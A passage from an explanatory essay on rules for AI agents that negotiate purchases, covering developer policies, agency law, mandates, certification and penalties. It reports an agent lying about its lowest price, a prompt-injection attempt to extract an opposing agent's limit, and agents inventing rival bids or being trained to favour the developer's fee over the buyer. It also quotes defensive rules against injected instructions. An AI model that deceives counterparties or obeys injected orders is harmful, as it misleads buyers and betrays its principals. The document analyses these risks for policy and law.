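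A cap is the only one of these remedies that helps a buyer who does nothing. To apply it, the agent needs a reliable figure for the going rate, and its principal should know about the limit before hiring it. Like Wertheimer's test of a fair price, a cap at the going rate ignores whether the buyer is rich or poor.

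## What rules do AI developers and the law set for these agents?

A car buyer gets a warning, extra time or a price cap only if somebody has the power to require it. The companies that train the models were the first to set rules for AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave and use it to guide training, so one sentence in it can affect every sale their agents handle. Legislatures have said less about AI agents, but courts have a long-established body of law about people who act for others.

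### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that now guides Claude, uses the word "principals" more broadly than lawyers do. The term covers Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and the *users* who talk to it. Everyone else in a conversation is a *non-principal*. One of the document's examples is a negotiation between two AI agents acting for different people, both of which might be copies of Claude.

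In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but should not represent that party's interests. The seller's agent may therefore try for $7,600, and doesn't have to split the surplus or work out what a weaker agent would have charged. Askell and colleagues also write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which is a reason for the agent not to quietly settle for $6,800 to spare the buyer.

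The constitution is stricter about bluffing than the lawyers' rules are. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including with technically true statements. If a seller would accept $6,000, Claude can't say that the seller won't go below $7,500. It also can't mention that the seller rejected $6,800 last week to make the buyer think the limit is higher, but it can refuse to discuss the limit. If the seller orders a bluff, Claude should normally decline, because Anthropic ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness.

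Anthropic admits that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. One example is the Claude Opus 4.7 agent that lied about its lowest price for a loaf of bread. Because Anthropic publishes its rule against lying, a misled buyer has grounds for complaint, but only after discovering the lie.

"Considerate" is harder to interpret than "honest". It could mean only that the agent must be polite, or that it must slow down for a confused buyer or not push the price above the going rate of $7,300. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they accept that rules work better where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the agent. Haggling seems to be such a case, because buyers could feign confusion to get a discount.

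It can also be unclear whether the buyer is a non-principal. Suppose a car dealership, as the operator, puts Claude in a chat window on its website. A buyer who types into the window is a user, and therefore one of Claude's principals, so Claude should pay attention to their wellbeing. If the same buyer emails the dealership and Claude reads the message, the buyer is a non-principal. The constitution gives operators priority over users in most respects, but it also guarantees users some protections. The dealership could probably tell Claude to act purely as its salesperson, but a buyer in the chat window may still expect neutral help, so Claude would need to make clear whom it was working for.

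### OpenAI's chain of command

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company has since updated, ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. *Root* rules, which nobody can override, come first. Most of them are prohibitions, such as those on breaking the law or helping to cause physical harm. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. Guidelines, which the context of a conversation can override, come last.

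Suppose the car's seller tells an agent built on an OpenAI model to invent a rival bid of $7,500. If that would be fraud, a root rule against breaking the law overrides the instruction. A false claim that the seller won't go below $7,500 is usually lawful, so the chain of command doesn't rule it out unless a separate rule on honesty does.

OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". An agent that handles a million sales clearly operates at scale, and one that frightens buyers into paying more would seem to violate this commitment. It is less clear that exaggerating a price limit would. The commitment appears in a passage about keeping humanity in control of AI and protecting civic life, rather than about ordinary sales such as buying a car.

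Both companies protect an agent from orders given by the other side. OpenAI gives no authority to quoted text or to the output of tools such as a web browser, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in such material as information. If the buyer's agent emails the seller's agent and tells it to reveal its lowest price, the seller's agent shouldn't obey. One entrant in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used *prompt injection*, the trick of hiding instructions in a message. These rules defend against that trick, but they don't protect an agent that believes a lie.

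The ranking also affects an agent's loyalty to its user. A shopping app's developer outranks the app's users, so it could tell the agent to favour certain shops. OpenAI gives developers broad freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose customers in an open market. Competition can discourage restrictions that users see, but they may not notice that an agent favours a sponsor.

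### Would a signed mandate help?

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still respecting a fair outcome. The report cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an account of it on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One person familiar with the work said that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. It was considering how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of an opposing agent. Another person, close to the company, said that it had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment, and it may never adopt these ideas.

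Colliander compares the signed document to a power of attorney. The instructions Anthropic drew up from its interviews in Project Deal were a less formal version. A signature would make it easier to show later what the user had authorised.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a mistake by a buyer's agent. The buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, but the agent secured a "discount" and agreed to pay $900. If a mandate had set a maximum of $500, the buyer could have shown that the agent exceeded it.

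But the phone's seller wouldn't know about the $500 maximum unless the buyer revealed it, which would give away the buyer's reservation price. The buyer could instead show the seller proof that the agent may buy a phone, with the price limit left out. The seller could then reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to pay $900. A payment account that refuses to spend more than $500 avoids this problem because it blocks the purchase without revealing the limit in advance.

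Checking with the principal could also have prevented the mistake, but each check causes a delay. If *p* is the chance that the agent is about to accept a deal its principal would reject, and *L* is the loss from such a deal, a check saves *pL* on average. If *d* is the chance that the other side leaves during the delay, and *G* is the principal's gain from a good deal, the delay costs about *dG*. Checking is worthwhile when

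*pL* > *dG*.

For a car, a 5% chance of a $400 mistake makes checking with the principal worth $20. If the delay creates a 1% chance of losing a sale that would gain the principal $1,000, it costs $10, so the agent should ask. For a $12 item in an office market, a 5% chance of a $5 mistake makes checking worth only 25 cents, and few people would want the interruption.

Wariness involves a similar trade-off. An agent that believes everything it is told may reveal its principal's limit or pay the price of a sound engine for a faulty one. If it believes nothing, it can't benefit from an honest seller's assurance and may walk away from good deals. Colliander reports that the person who spoke to the *Financial Times* said Anthropic wanted agents to be suspicious without becoming "paranoid". The constitution already lets Claude treat an agent with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial, but a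 clever opponent may have got what it wanted by then.

### What would a certificate test?

In the report on Project Swap, Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with US stockbrokers, who owe their customers best execution. Brokers and advisers must also pass licensing exams. Colliander reports that the researchers thought AI agents might need an equivalent certificate and a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

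The comprehension test addresses a weakness, since the agents in Anthropic's book market often misjudged their principals' taste. A certificate could require a minimum score before an agent spends anyone's money, or a longer interview for expensive purchases. An ordinary licensing exam would be less informative, because a language model can recite the rule against inventing a rival bid and still invent one. Examiners would need to watch it bargain.

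Both tests would mainly protect the principal. An agent could pass them by understanding exactly what the seller wants and getting the best available price, even if it frightened buyers into paying that price. To protect buyers, an examiner could have the agent sell cars with known faults and count how often it made false statements or invented deadlines. The proposed certificate for pricing agents that don't collude is closer to this kind of test because it would protect customers who never chose the agent.

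A certificate would also need regular updating, because developers replace their models every few months. A principal's instructions can change how a model bargains, so a single test with neutral instructions would reveal little about how it behaves when a user asks it to be ruthless. An examiner could test the model with the harshest instructions it is likely to receive and repeat the test after each major update.

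### Who is bound by what an agent agrees?

Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have thought hard about getting an agent to do what its principal wants, but less about loyalty and the people the agent deals with. Both are central to agency law, the rules for people who act on another's behalf.

Under these rules, a human agent can bind a principal in two main ways. The agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has told or allowed them to do. The agent has *apparent authority* if the principal's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If a human assistant had negotiated for the iPhone with the same $500 maximum, they would have had no actual authority to pay $900. But if the buyer had told the seller, "my assistant handles my purchases", the seller could probably hold the buyer to the $900 price.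 The buyer could then claim the extra $400 from the assistant.

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If the car's seller learns that the agent promised new tyres and still keeps the buyer's money, the seller usually has to supply the tyres.

American law doesn't treat software as an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, describes computer programs as tools of the people who use them. For the user, the practical result is often the same as with a human agent, or harsher. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. But the phone's buyer can't sue the assistant for the missing $400 and would have to claim against the developer, whose terms of service may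 limit what it owes.

The same act gives some protection to people who deal with software. If a buyer accidentally types $7,600 instead of $7,200 and the seller's agent offers no chance to correct it, the buyer can usually cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the car unused. The seller's agent can avoid this risk by repeating the final price and asking the buyer to confirm it.

A business can also be responsible for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a grieving passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a dealership whose agent promises a buyer a one-year warranty shouldn't be able to disown the promise.

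It is harder to decide whether the law should treat a seller as knowing what an AI agent finds. Suppose the agent discovers an engine fault in a car's service records and tells neither the buyer nor the seller. The law generally treats facts that a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal, so under that rule the seller couldn't claim ignorance. If the AI agent is only a tool, a court might treat the records like papers in a filing cabinet that the seller never opened. That would reward sellers for not reading what their agents find. Treating the agent's knowledge as the seller's would be fairer to the buyer, who had no access to the records.

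Agency law usually lets a human agent make a contract without revealing that they have a principal, but the agent is then personally bound by it, which gives the other side somebody to sue. Software can't be bound by a contract, so concealing who is behind an AI agent would leave the other side worse off than concealing who is behind a human one.

### Loyalty when the developer also gets paid

A human agent may not secretly take money from the other side. If they do, the principal can usually claim the payment, even if the deal was good. Meta's plan to charge businesses for sales that Muse helps complete raises this issue.

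Suppose Muse is acting for the car's buyer, and Meta takes a hypothetical fee of 1% of the price. Muse can accept a price of $7,600 now or keep looking, with a 70% chance of finding a similar car for $7,200 and a 30% chance of finding nothing.

| Choice | Buyer's average gain | Meta's average fee |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $7,600 now | $400 | $76.00 |
| Keep looking | $560 | $50.40 |

Meta does better if Muse stops looking, although the buyer does better if it keeps looking. If Meta trained Muse to complete more sales, Muse might learn to stop too early without being told to favour Meta, and the buyer would see only a successful purchase.

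One proposal is to make developers *fiduciaries*, with a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a version of this for online companies that hold people's personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the behaviour that a duty to users would forbid. The objection applies to Meta's fee too. But the case for a fiduciary duty is stronger for an agent than for a social network, because the agent spends the user's money and claims to act for the user.

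A duty of loyalty could require Meta to disclose the fee and get the buyer's consent, or to give the fee to the buyer. It would not help the car's seller, and it could even make bargaining harsher, since a developer that fears a lawsuit from its own user has a reason to have its agent pursue every dollar. A legislature that creates such a duty would therefore also need to adopt the rule for human agents that loyalty never requires deception or pressure.

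The duty is also hard to apply when one company serves both sides. If Muse represents both the buyer and the seller, Meta can't put both users' interests first when they negotiate the price. It could keep the two agents' information separate and promise each user an equally capable agent. Giving customers on a cheaper plan a weaker model would break that promise, though it might be acceptable if Meta told them.

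### What legislatures and regulators have done

Existing law deals more with identifying AI agents than with how hard they may bargain. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale. Under both laws, an agent could disclose that it is software and then bargain the buyer up to $7,950.

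Under another California law, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. The law doesn't set how much the seller and the developer should each pay.

Financial regulators are at an earlier stage. After the brokerage Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, US lawmakers questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission about the tools' safety and effect on investor protections, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). It is unclear who owes the duty of best execution when a customer's own agent decides what to trade.

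Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf didn't yet exist, 凤凰网 reports. It was right that there were no rules specific to these agents, but fraud, contract and consumer law still apply to the people who use them.

### Who writes the rule, and who pays when an agent breaks it?

Principals, developers, marketplaces and legislatures can all write rules for agents, and they see different parts of what an agent does.

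| Who writes the rule | Example | Who can detect a breach | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | A signed mandate | The principal, by checking the agent's log | The principal, unless the developer pays compensation |
| Developer | Claude's constitution | The developer, by testing models or reading transcripts | The misled counterparty |
| Marketplace | eBay's ban on fake bids | The marketplace, by comparing bids and accounts | The trader, if the marketplace orders a refund or closes the account |
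| Legislature | Laws against fraud | Victims, regulators and courts | Whoever the court holds liable |

A principal can give its agent the most specific rules, but has little reason to protect the counterparty. A developer can change every copy of a model at once, but if its rules are strict, it may lose customers to a company with more aggressive agents. Legislatures can bind both principals and developers, but a buyer who doesn't know that a rival bid was false won't sue over it.

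Marketplaces are well placed to check, because they can often see both sides' messages and the other bids. Shahidi and Rusak, who study markets with AI agents, argue that such agents make it cheaper to verify identities, enforce contracts and find out what people want. A marketplace could require each agent to prove that it acts for a real person, and check any rival bid the agent mentions against the site's records. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices rise, so it may be quicker to ban an agent that helps customers shop elsewhere than one that persuades them to overpay.

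The chance of detection affects how large a penalty has to be. Suppose the seller's agent invents a bid and gets $600 more than it otherwise would have. If *q* is the chance that someone discovers the lie and *F* is the total the seller then has to pay, lying stops being profitable on average when

*qF* ≥ 600.

If buyers discover one such lie in 50, the seller would have to pay $30,000 for each discovered lie to cancel the average profit from lying. An order to return the $600 would reduce that average by only $12. If a marketplace checks one sale in ten and always recognises an invented bid, a $6,000 penalty is enough. Better detection therefore allows smaller penalties, which matters when an agent might lie without the seller's knowledge.

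The seller shouldn't always pay the penalty when its agent cites a false rival bid. If the seller falsely told the agent about the bid and the agent repeated it in good faith, the seller is responsible. If the seller asked only for a good price and the agent made up the bid, the developer was better able to prevent the lie, because it could have tested for false bids before releasing the model. In that case, the seller should still return the extra $600, but the developer should pay any further penalty. A log of what the seller told the agent and what the agent told the buyer would usually distinguish the two cases, provided the developer has to keep it and the buyer has a right to see the relevant part after a complaint. The seller's real limit could stay hidden, since the buyer needs to know only where the false bid came from.
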